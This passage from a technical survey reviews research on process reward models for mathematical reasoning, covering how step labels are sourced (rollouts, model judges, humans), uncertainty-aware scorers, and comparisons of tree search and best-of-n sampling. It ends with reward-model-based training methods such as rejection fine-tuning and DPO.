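Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to rollout-based step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They are part of Alibaba's Qwen team and had built a large rollout-labelled dataset, but found that a model learned much more about where solutions go wrong from human labels. They argue that a process reward model should judge whether a step is correct, which is fixed once the step is written, whereas rollouts estimate what a particular policy will probably do next.

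To compare the sources of labels, they trained reward models on four datasets and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model chose among eight solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and its score was the average accuracy on seven problem sets. The second test was ProcessBench, in which a model must identify the first wrong step of a solution or say that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model that always reports an error, or never does, scores zero.

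| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the labels account for the 6.4-point difference in F1. Training on human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the least data. It also generalized to harder problems, although the human labels cover only MATH.

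The details partly support the explanation. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the model trained on the team's own rollouts wrongly reported an error in 46% of the sound solutions. A scorer that has learned value would do this, because even an error-free partial solution to a very hard problem has a low value. But the model trained on the Math-Shepherd data failed in the opposite way, passing 95% of the sound solutions and locating only 4% of the errors, so mistaking value for correctness can't fully explain the results.

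Best-of-8 gives a different ranking, with the team's own rollouts first and human labels third. The differences are small, and majority voting beat all four at 66.2. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the test itself. Best-of-n gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is flawed, so it penalises a reward model that notices the flaw. They also looked at ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but contain an error. The original Math-Shepherd model located the error in 14% of these, and their model trained on human labels in 38%. (These are averages over four problem sets, one of which supplied only seven cases.)

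Four open process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, also gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, such a model works much like an outcome reward model.

The objection is more serious when the goal is to check whether a proof or derivation is sound, which requires correctness. Value may well be more useful for getting right answers from a fixed policy, because it could distinguish A from B in the adding problem when correctness could not. The rule for combining step scores has to suit the type of label. As the theory predicts, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on rollouts chose best using the last step's score, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on human or model-judged labels.

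### Keeping the labels that agree

The Qwen team's remedy combines rollouts with a model judge. They keep a solution for training only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this test. A reward model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels. *R-PRM* (2025) also describes rollout labels as biased and noisy. It says the combination reduces the noise, but that the shortage of good step-level data remains unsolved.

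Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering. Before filtering there was little difference, and Wang, Li and colleagues had also found no difference. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better, with reward models trained on them classifying 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Filtering may favor hard labels because it removes many of the lucky and unlucky rollouts that corrupt them, but nobody has compared the two kinds of label on all three datasets. When rollouts are the only source of labels, Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a step as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeds, because every stricter threshold they tried did worse.

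The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 in best-of-8, 1.4 points above voting, and 73.5 on ProcessBench, where the judge that helped filter its training data scored only 61.2. A model trained this way can outperform the judge because the rollouts filter out many of the judge's mistakes.

The 72-billion-parameter version scored 69.3 in best-of-8, against 68.9 for an outcome reward model of the same size. On ProcessBench, it scored 78.3 against 38.9. Better step labels thus greatly improved how well the model located errors, but barely improved how well it chose among eight solutions.

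### Predicting how far to trust a score

Three papers from 2026 each address a different weakness of rollout labels. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept that the label measures value and try to account for its noise. Ordinary training on soft labels treats 8 successes in 16 rollouts as if the value were exactly 0.5. Their model, BetaPRM, instead predicts a distribution over possible values. The distribution's mean, μ, serves as the usual score, and its concentration, κ, measures how tightly the distribution is gathered around that mean.

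The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed count. Suppose μ is 0.5. With κ = 2, the model's distribution over the value is uniform from 0 to 1, so every count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%, and the loss is 2.8. With a very large κ, the distribution is concentrated near 0.5. A count of 8 then has a probability of 19.6% and a loss of 1.6, while a count of 2 has a probability of only 0.18% and a loss of 6.3. A high κ therefore reduces the loss only for prefixes whose value the model can predict. An extra penalty discourages a high κ where μ is far from the observed share.

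The experiments used mathematics problems with images. Each of four base models was trained both as a BetaPRM and as an ordinary process reward model, using the same counts from 16 rollouts. Each resulting model then chose among 16 solutions by one policy. BetaPRM's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher. Its selection rule subtracts a penalty for every very uncertain step, while the ordinary model's rule averages the scores, so the gain reflects the new rule as well as the new training. The two were about equal at locating wrong steps, which is unsurprising because BetaPRM still estimates value, only more carefully.

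### Training without an answer key

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without rollouts, step labels and even known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off how probable a language model finds each sign. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The possible positions of the first error then score as follows:

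- Step 1: 0.1
- Step 2: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Step 3: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50
- No error: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22

Judged alone, the solution most probably goes wrong in step 3. The new element is scoring a batch of solutions in one long prompt, so that each solution and its proposed signs serve as examples for the next. Reinforcement learning then trains a process reward model to propose the error positions that make the whole batch most plausible. The joint score can be spuriously high when every solution gets the same label, so the method needs a correction.

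The trained model averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same 14-billion-parameter language model judging each solution separately. Its score falls between the Qwen team's 40.1 for rollout labels and 56.5 for human labels, although those two figures come from a smaller base model specialised in mathematics.

In best-of-8, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1% on three problem sets, and a model trained the same way on human labels averaged 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly. But the test barely distinguishes between reward models. Eight others scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including the Qwen team's filtered 7-billion-parameter model, which scores about 25 points higher on ProcessBench.

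The reward model helped more with 256 samples from small policies, beating voting by about 4 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by about 3 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. For larger policies, voting was again hard to beat. The method is limited because its signal comes entirely from the language model's existing judgments. If the model consistently accepts a false rule of algebra, the method has no answer key to correct the error.

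### Learning which step to blame

Jia and colleagues still use the answer key, but not rollouts. They treat a solution as wrong exactly when at least one prefix contains an error. The reward model predicts an error probability p for every prefix, and a formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution. Training compares that probability with the answer checker's result.

Jia and colleagues combine the prefixes' error probabilities in a weighted average, where a prefix with error probability p has a weight proportional to e^(p/α). Every prefix influences the result, and those with higher error probabilities influence it more. If the formula were the maximum instead, a model could predict the verdict from the last prefix alone, since that is the complete solution, and learn nothing about earlier steps. This happened in preliminary experiments. For error probabilities of 0.1,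 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.90, while the weighted average is 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2.

This method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench when trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model as the base. Rollout labels in the style of Math-Shepherd scored 27.8, OmegaPRM's method 30.8, and the best earlier method, which learns to rank prefixes, 38.1. The 2.1-point lead over that last method is less secure than it looks, because Jia and colleagues chose α on the MATH part of the benchmark, and the lead shrinks to 1.0 point on the other three parts.

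Another experiment suggests what holds such methods back. Jia and colleagues took PRM800K and reduced its human step labels to one label per solution, which was "wrong" if any step was wrong. Trained on these, a 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched one that had seen all the step labels. These solution labels are better than an answer checker's, because they also reject right answers with faulty reasoning. Much of the harm in automatic labels may therefore come from false positives, and less from not knowing where the error is. (The closest match came with α = 0.2, which was also the best setting on the benchmark, so the gap may be somewhat larger in practice.)

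### Writing an assessment before the verdict

All the reward models described so far read a solution and output numbers directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment. For solution C to the problem about Beth's cookies, it can calculate 96 ÷ 16 before assessing whether 5 is right. The software then reads the verdict from the text, or uses the probability of the word "yes" as a score. Because sampling produces a different assessment each time, the software can also average several verdicts.

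The simplest version is an ordinary language model with instructions to criticise the solution. Small models are bad at this. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model makes a very poor critic, but the same model becomes a useful plain scorer after training:

| Use of the same 7-billion-parameter model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Critic, with instructions only | 19.9 |
| Plain scorer, rollout labels from the Qwen team | 40.1 |
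| Plain scorer, final answers only (Jia and colleagues) | 40.2 |
| Plain scorer, labels from a model judge | 46.5 |
| Plain scorer, human labels | 56.5 |
| Plain scorer, rollouts and judge in agreement | 73.5 |

Models that reason at length are better critics. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, scored 71.5, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size but answers without long reasoning, scored 61.2. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, compared with 78.3 for the best plain scorer. It led that scorer by 5.9 points on GSM8K and 8.3 on MATH, and by 12.9 on OlympiadBench and 11.3 on Omni-MATH, the two harder sets. Both reasoning models date from 2024, so newer ones presumably do better.

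Written reasoning alone doesn't make a model a reliable judge of solutions. QwQ wrongly found errors in 45% of the sound solutions to olympiad problems, and the 7-billion-parameter plain scorer with filtered labels slightly outperformed it overall with a fraction of the compute. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of written reasoning, because the critics and the scorers also differ in size and training.

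A developer can also train a generative reward model, for example by having it write several assessments of each labelled solution and training it on those with the right verdict. This filter lets through false positives, because an assessment can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, just as a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the verdict is only "right" or "wrong", a random guess passes half the time. Asking for the position of the first error makes lucky guesses less likely to pass.

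### Another solution or another check

A written assessment can be as long as the solution it assesses, so the same tokens could have been used to generate another solution. Whether an assessment or another solution is the better use of those tokens depends on what limits accuracy on the problem.

Suppose each solution and each check uses one unit of a 40-unit budget, and the policy is right with probability 0.2. Each check accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. With one check per solution, the budget covers 20 solutions, and a randomly chosen accepted solution is correct 69% of the time. This is the ceiling found earlier, so more solutions wouldn't help. If the software instead checks every accepted solution a second time and requires both checks to pass, the budget covers about 18 solutions and accuracy rises to 92%.

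That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If half the wrong solutions that pass a first check would pass any number of checks by the same model, a solution that passes both is correct only 79% of the time, compared with 95% if the mistakes are unrelated. Repeating the check reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors the model makes every time.

On a problem with p = 0.01, the same 40 units are enough for about 19 solutions with checks. The chance that at least one of them is correct is only 17%, so coverage is the limit here. Until coverage improves, the budget is better spent on more solutions than on checks.

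Majority voting needs no checks, so it could use all 40 units for solutions. To justify using some of those units for checks, a generative reward model therefore has to pick the right answer on problems where that answer appears among the solutions but a wrong one appears more often.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that a large reward model considerably improved the choice among a small policy's solutions, but a small reward model did worse than voting at choosing among a large policy's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had preferred a large policy with a small reward model, but they were comparing it with a small policy and a large reward model, not with voting.

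A scorer that estimates its own uncertainty can help determine how much more to generate for each problem. Li and colleagues used BetaPRM, a plain scorer, to guide the generation of up to 16 solutions in stages. The software stops once the best solution is clearly ahead, allowing for the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise it takes a strong rival, cuts it before a doubtful step and has the policy continue from there. Across four benchmarks and two reward models, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than drawing all 16 solutions and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Without the early stop, accuracy on most of the benchmarks was lower than with the ordinary 16, perhaps because each extra candidate was another chance for the scorer to rate a wrong solution too highly.

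## Experiments on tree search guided by a reward model

Tree search can look better than best-of-n simply because it generates more text. A beam search that keeps four partial solutions and proposes six next steps for each generates 24 steps per round, or 240 over ten rounds. That is the same number of steps as in 24 complete ten-step solutions, so the fair comparison is with best-of-24. Best-of-4 also ends with four complete solutions, but the search would generate six times as much text.

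### Counting the discarded steps

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier work for ignoring how much computation search uses, and compared methods at similar token counts. (They are a different group from the Feng and colleagues who proposed twisted sequential Monte Carlo.) Their policy was a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. A second model of the same size, trained only on final outcomes, estimated the value of partial solutions and scored complete ones.

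They tried several searches, including the form of MCTS used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. This form scores a new node directly with the learned model, so it needs no rollout to the end of a solution. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens per problem in brackets.

| Task | One solution | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Best search for one solution |
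|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98) | 46.8% (500) | 52.3% (500) | 52.5% (485) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 14.6% (684) | 50.6% (684) | 71.3% (670) |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 48.8% (92) | 61.1% (273) | 83.2% (273) | 99.4% (190) |

These accuracies are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. On GSM8K, greedy search, the simplest search method, beat weighted voting by about three problems out of 1,300. AlphaZero's form of MCTS scored 51.9%, and a variant that restarts from the problem statement scored 47.8% while using 3,400 tokens.

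Search was much better in the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. The first move combines two of the numbers, and there are at most 36 ways to do that (six pairs, with six possible results each), so a search can consider most of the possible moves. The best variant solved 80.7% of the puzzles when it considered up to 50 next steps at each node, 71.3% with 20, and 43.8% with six. The last result is worse than that of weighted voting, though the search presumably used fewer tokens. The next sentence of a word problem has far more possibilities. The GSM8K tree had only six branches at each node, and the search kept these once it had sampled them, whereas independent samples were not limited to those branches.

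The quality of the scorer mattered at least as much as the type of search. Feng, Wan and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to judge partial solutions, without training it for the task. With the same fine-tuned policy and the same kind of search, accuracy on the Game of 24 was 21.0% with GPT-3.5's judgments and 64.8% with the trained model's. On GSM8K, the figures were 45.8% and 52.5%.

They also used search to produce training data. After one round of training on solutions found by MCTS, the GSM8K policy's single-solution accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling raised it to 47.5%, so search again added almost nothing on GSM8K.

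### Hard problems and small budgets

Snell, Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley found a clearer benefit on mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They used a PaLM 2 model as the policy and tested it on MATH-500. They first trained a reward model on PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited its errors, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions. They then labelled steps with rollouts from their own policy, so the reward model estimated that policy's value.

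The beam search has a budget of N candidates per round. With N = 16 and a beam width of 4, the policy generates 16 first steps, the search keeps the best four, and the policy generates four continuations of each, for 16 in total. The search produces about as much text as 16 complete solutions, so best-of-16 is the fair comparison. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's score for the last step.

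With small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and near the maximum of 256 it often did worse. Snell and colleagues then divided the questions into five equal groups according to how often the policy solved them:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-n didn't.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better.
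- On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

This pattern fits the earlier ten-step example. Checking each step helped most there when the policy often got steps wrong, and a weak scorer did harm when the policy usually got them right. On the hardest problems, the policy may never propose a necessary step.

The solutions themselves also showed overoptimisation. Some ended in repetitive steps that added no information but presumably scored well, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which lets the policy write up to three more steps before the reward model scores a branch. This should make each score more accurate, but it takes up to four times as much compute, and lookahead generally did worst when all methods had the same compute budget. They regard lookahead search as representative of how MCTS would work with an already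 trained reward model.

They next picked the best method for each difficulty group, using half the questions to choose and the other half to test. This nearly matched best-of-64 with a budget of only 16. However, that budget leaves out the computation used to estimate each question's difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 solutions per question, eight times their largest search budget. To save computation in practice, they would need a way to estimate difficulty with less of it.

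### Sharing the budget among branches

Beam search either keeps or discards each partial solution. *Inference Scaling Laws*, which contains the theorem on weighted voting discussed earlier, introduces REBASE (reward balanced search). At each depth, REBASE divides a fixed number of continuations among the partial solutions according to a softmax of their scores. In its plain form, the softmax makes each share proportional to e^score.

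The three first steps for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, A, B and C, had values of 0.90, 0.38 and 0.10. If the reward model estimated these exactly, REBASE would give them 49%, 29% and 22% of the continuations, or five, three and two out of ten. Greedy search would give all ten to A. REBASE wastes some text on C, but it can keep a good branch that has a mediocre score, much as twisted sequential Monte Carlo can.

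*Inference Scaling Laws* measured computation directly in experiments that included GSM8K and MATH-500. REBASE beat both sampling and MCTS for every policy tested. MCTS combined poorly with weighted voting because it left many solutions unfinished, which reduced the number of votes. Part of REBASE's advantage over MCTS may therefore come from finishing more solutions, but that can't explain its advantage over sampling.

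REBASE also let a small policy compete with a larger one. Llemma-7B, an open mathematics model, matched the 34-billion-parameter version with about half the computation. It also beat majority voting with the larger model at every compute budget, though this second result is less impressive because majority voting used no reward model.

Snell and colleagues similarly compared their policy with a model about 14 times as large. With total computation held equal, the small policy with extra computation at test time could do better on easy and intermediate questions, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones. The larger model generated only one solution per question, so the comparison measures the benefit of extra computation at test time, whether the small policy uses it for search or for sampling.

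rStar-Math achieved high scores with a small policy. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how its 7-billion-parameter policy wrote each step as an explanation with Python code, which was run to help check the step. Over four rounds, MCTS on 747,000 problems supplied training data for both the policy and its process reward model. The system then solved 90.0% of MATH problems and 53.3% of AIME problems. These scores reflect both the training and the search at test time, so they don't show how much better the search was than sampling from the same trained policy. A different 7-billion-parameter policy later reached 88.2% on MATH with best-of-8 alone.

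In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), Qiao, Zhou and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025) for the claim that extra computation at test time lets small models match or surpass larger ones on hard mathematics and programming.

### A test on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues, whose three scenarios for reward-model quality appeared in the theory section, made the broadest direct comparison. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which was trained on filtered labels. The 23 problem sets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2025. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the sets and how much text it generated relative to eight complete solutions.

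| Method | Accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of eight solutions | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-8, by last step's score | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Beam search, four kept, six proposals each | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, 6 proposals | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 proposals | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Greedy search with a stopping rule | 71.4% | 1.7 |
| Majority voting over eight solutions | 71.4% | 1.0 |
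| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

No search method beat best-of-8, although most had more text to choose from. Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods set by set with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8, and greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, with or without the stopping rule. Raising the number of proposals in greedy search from 6 to 20 more than tripled the computation without improving the result, which suggests that the reward model couldn't make use of the additional proposals.

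Best-first search reached a complete solution on only 53% of problems, so it probably failed most often by not finishing. Changing it to favour deeper branches raised this share to 57% and its accuracy to 48.1%.

One very poor result lowers the average for MCTS. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Even the worst rule for choosing among eight samples scored 69.0% there, so a technical fault seems more likely than a bad choice of solutions. Without MMLU-STEM, the two methods look about equally accurate, with MCTS averaging 73.0% and best-of-8 averaging 72.6%, but MCTS still used nearly 11 times as much text.

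Results on the hardest sets give some support to Snell and colleagues' finding about difficulty. On the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and MCTS 15. Coverage was 13, meaning that a perfect choice among the eight solutions would have solved 13 problems, fewer than either search. But the searches had larger budgets, and more samples would also have raised coverage. On OlympiadBench, which is also hard, best-of-8 was slightly ahead of both searches. Comparing beam search with best-of-21 and MCTS with best-of-87 would settle whether search helps beyond its larger budget.

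### Do the scores get worse early in a solution?

Cinquin and colleagues blame the reward model's scoring of unfinished solutions. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the reward model's training problems, than on other datasets.

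Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect scorer. Suppose half of all partial solutions have A's value of 0.90 and half have B's value of 0.38. A scorer that output exactly these values would have a correlation of 0.54 with the final result, because the result also depends on the steps the policy samples later. For complete solutions, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of 1. The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore shows that early scores are less informative, but not how much of the drop is due to the reward model's errors.

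The type of label may be part of the explanation. The Qwen team trained this reward model to recognise wrong steps, so it should score a correct but unpromising step like B as high as A. Snell and colleagues trained theirs on rollouts from the policy it would guide, which is better suited to search. They found a benefit on medium-hard problems, while Cinquin and colleagues found none overall. Since the two studies also differ in policy, problems and search settings, this is only a plausible reason for the disagreement.

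Cinquin and colleagues tested a single pair of models. They expect the result to extend to reward models with similar weaknesses, but a better reward model or a softer search such as REBASE might still beat sampling.

### What step scores respond to

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated what a reward model uses to score a step in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* They split each step into a plan in words and the calculation that carries it out. For step A in the adding problem, the plan is to pair the first number with the last, and the calculation is 1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101 and so on. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the two parts in separate calls.

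They ran MCTS on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, with 500 iterations per problem, and collected pairs of steps whose estimated values differed by more than 0.7. They then trained four reward models on these pairs, giving each model a different part of the text. In the test, each model guided a greedy search that considered five candidates for every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

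| What the reward model reads | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All plans and calculations so far | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| All calculations so far, no plans | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Only the newest calculation | 82.1 | 37.5 |
| Everything before the step, plus its plan | 79.4 | 31.0 |

Removing all the plans made no significant difference on either problem set, or with a second base model, Qwen2-7B. On MATH, the newest calculation alone gave 6.3 of the 7.4 points gained with the full text. On GSM8K it gave 3.6 of 7.7 points, so there the reward model evidently also used how the calculations fit together.

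A reward model that scored the next plan before its calculation was available gave almost no benefit on MATH. It helped somewhat more on GSM8K with Qwen2-7B, adding 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that such models have difficulty assessing logical coherence in natural language.

This is a problem for the main argument for tree search. A search gains most if it can reject a poor approach before the policy has spent many steps on it. In the adding problem, both calculations are correct, so a reward model will prefer A to B only if it rates pairing the numbers as a better plan than adding them one by one. The models in this experiment seem to have been much better at judging calculations than plans, and best-of-n can use that ability too, since complete solutions also contain calculations. However, the reward models were small and date from 2024, and larger ones may judge plans better.

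The gains in the table don't show that search beats sampling, because a greedy search with five candidates per step generates about as much text as five complete solutions, while the baseline generated only one. A larger search kept three partial solutions and considered ten candidates for each, six times as many candidates per round. Accuracy rose modestly further, from 85.8% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 39.6% to 40.2% on MATH.

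Ma and colleagues also noticed that their searches favoured short solutions. Snell and colleagues saw very short solutions too, and in the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, MCTS solutions averaged 8.8 steps, compared with 9.7 for sampling. A shorter solution has fewer steps that could be wrong, but it may omit one that the answer needs.

### Searching with uncertain scores

If early scores are unreliable, a search could avoid deleting a branch until it has more evidence. BetaPRM, the reward model that predicts both a value μ and a concentration κ, makes this possible by giving each score a standard deviation:

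σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.6 has a σ of 0.28 if κ is 2 and 0.07 if κ is 50. Li, Huang and colleagues use μ and σ to decide where their staged version of best-of-16 cuts a strong rival solution and generates a new continuation. They choose the first step where μ minus a multiple of σ is below a threshold. With a multiple of 1 and a threshold of 0.4, the step with κ = 2 would fail (0.32) and the step with κ = 50 would pass (0.53). If every step passes, they choose the most uncertain one.

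The continuations form a tree, but the search starts from complete solutions and works backwards. It never discards a partial solution before completing it at least once, and it keeps the original solution among the candidates. The experiments compared the method only with ordinary best-of-16, not with beam search or MCTS.

Qiao and colleagues point out a source of error that κ doesn't capture. Rollout labels measure the value for the policy that wrote the rollouts, π₁, but the search may use a different policy, π₂. If r is the reward model's score for a partial solution and q(π) is its true value for policy π, the error in the score is

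r − q(π₂) = [r − q(π₁)] + [q(π₁) − q(π₂)]

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error, which better training can reduce. The second comes from the change of policy. Suppose a strong policy makes a mistake in one addition out of 1,000, so it finishes correctly from B with probability 0.999^96, or 91%, compared with 38% for the weaker policy in the earlier example. A reward model that had learned the strong policy's values perfectly would still overrate B by 53 percentage points for the weaker policy, and would give little reason to prefer A.

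Qiao and colleagues compared a reward model's scores for partial solutions with how often a 2-billion-parameter policy completed those solutions correctly. The reward model, which was trained on existing rollout labels, gave scores that were too high on average, and the bias was greater on a problem set it hadn't seen in training.

Their remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Another network learns how much weight to give each model for a given partial solution, and a second step gives more weight to lower scores, in proportion to e^(−r/β), where r is the score. If two equally weighted models give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.70. With β = 0.2, the second step gives the lower score 88% of the weight, and the combined score is 0.55. When the models agree on a branch, its score stays the same, so the search becomes more conservative only where they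 disagree.

Qiao and colleagues report more accurate scores and better results at test time, again on problems with images. But the combined score can never be lower than the lowest individual score. If all the reward models learned from the same strong policy, they may all overrate B by a similar amount, and the adjustment would correct very little. Labels from rollouts by the policy used in the search would address the cause more directly, but they take a lot of compute to produce and go out of date when the policy changes.

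### Policies that backtrack by themselves

None of the comparisons of search with sampling described above used a policy that reasons at length before answering. Within a single text, such a policy tries an approach, checks it and returns to an earlier point if the approach fails. It therefore does part of what a tree search does, without a separate reward model.

A policy's ability to correct its own errors weakens the case for an outside search. In the earlier calculation for a ten-step problem, a policy that got each step right half the time and never recovered from an error produced one correct solution in 1,024. If it caught and fixed 90% of its wrong steps, each step would end up right 95% of the time, and about 60% of its solutions would be correct. That is the easy case in the earlier table, where checking every step gained almost nothing over best-of-n, even with a fairly good scorer.

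Recovery also changes what a score should measure. A policy that reliably corrects its errors might finish correctly from C, the step with the miscounted pairs, almost as often as from A. A search guided by a reward model trained to reject wrong steps would discard C, even though the policy could have repaired it. It would be more suitable to score a step by its value, the probability that the policy finishes correctly from there, but estimating this would require long rollouts by the same policy.

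Snell and colleagues studied an early form of this behaviour by fine-tuning their policy to revise its own answers, with up to four earlier attempts in context. Revising in sequence narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, while hard ones did better with a mix of revisions and fresh starts, perhaps because a revision tends to keep the original approach. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed a vote or a reward model to choose among the attempts.

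Whether a model trained to reason at length should write one long text or several shorter ones depends on whether the user wants to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1.1-32B on MATH-500, comparing reasoning of between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens with majority voting over solutions of a fixed length. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster because a computer can generate separate solutions at the same time.

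Beam search shares some of this speed disadvantage because it must wait for each round's scores before starting the next. Best-of-n needs scores only at the end, so a search that saves tokens could still take longer.

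## Experiments on training with reward models and with answer checking

Best-of-n and tree search leave the policy unchanged, so they need extra samples for every new problem. Training does the extra sampling in advance. The policy writes solutions to problems with known answers, an answer checker or a reward model grades them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the higher-graded ones more probable. Training also tests a reward model more severely than selection does. Best-of-64 can select a wrongly high-scored solution only if one appears among 64 samples from a fixed policy, whereas training can produce a policy that exploits the same scoring error every time.

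### Fine-tuning on solutions that pass

The simplest method, which Uesato and colleagues used, is to fine-tune the policy only on solutions with right answers. Of the six solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies, the policy would learn to imitate A and B.

Training results depend on which policy writes the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two versions of a training method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One version drew all its solutions from the starting policy, and the other kept drawing new ones from the policy as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but the second was clearly ahead later, when the policy no longer resembled the starting one.

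As well as raising trace error, the method wastes the wrong solutions, which are usually the majority on hard problems.

### Right-wrong pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both right and wrong solutions. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate output layer for scores, because it reads a score off the probabilities that the model gives to whole responses. Let G be a frozen copy of the starting model and V the copy in training. The score of a solution y to a problem x is

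r̂(x, y) = β log [V(y|x) / G(y|x)]

and the loss for a right solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ is

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with r̂ as the score. The constant β sets how much a change in probability affects the score. At the start of training, V equals G, so both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes A twice as probable as before and C half as probable. The scores are then 0.35 and −0.35, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss would be the same if A had become half as probable and C an eighth as probable. DPO therefore widens the gap between right and wrong solutions but doesn't guarantee that the right ones become more likely.

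Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a reward model in *V-STaR*. They started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and ran three rounds on GSM8K, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each round. They trained the policy only on correct solutions, and the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

On mathematics, V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods of self-training and of training a reward model. The comparison with self-training favours V-STaR, because it chose the best of 64 solutions while the self-trained policies gave one. V-STaR also beat a better control, a single round with the same total number of training samples. The later rounds helped because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to recognise, which are more useful for training a reward model.

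An ordinary outcome reward model's choices on GSM8K stopped improving beyond four candidates, while those of the DPO version, trained on the same data, kept improving up to about 16. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters in both models, so the ordinary one might have done better with full training.

Hosseini and colleagues also had the DPO-trained model write solutions. Within 2,000 updates it had become much better at ranking other solutions, but its ability to solve problems began to fall after a small number of updates. The DPO loss can decrease even when right solutions become less likely, as long as the probability of wrong ones falls more. That may be why the policy and the reward model work best as separate models here.

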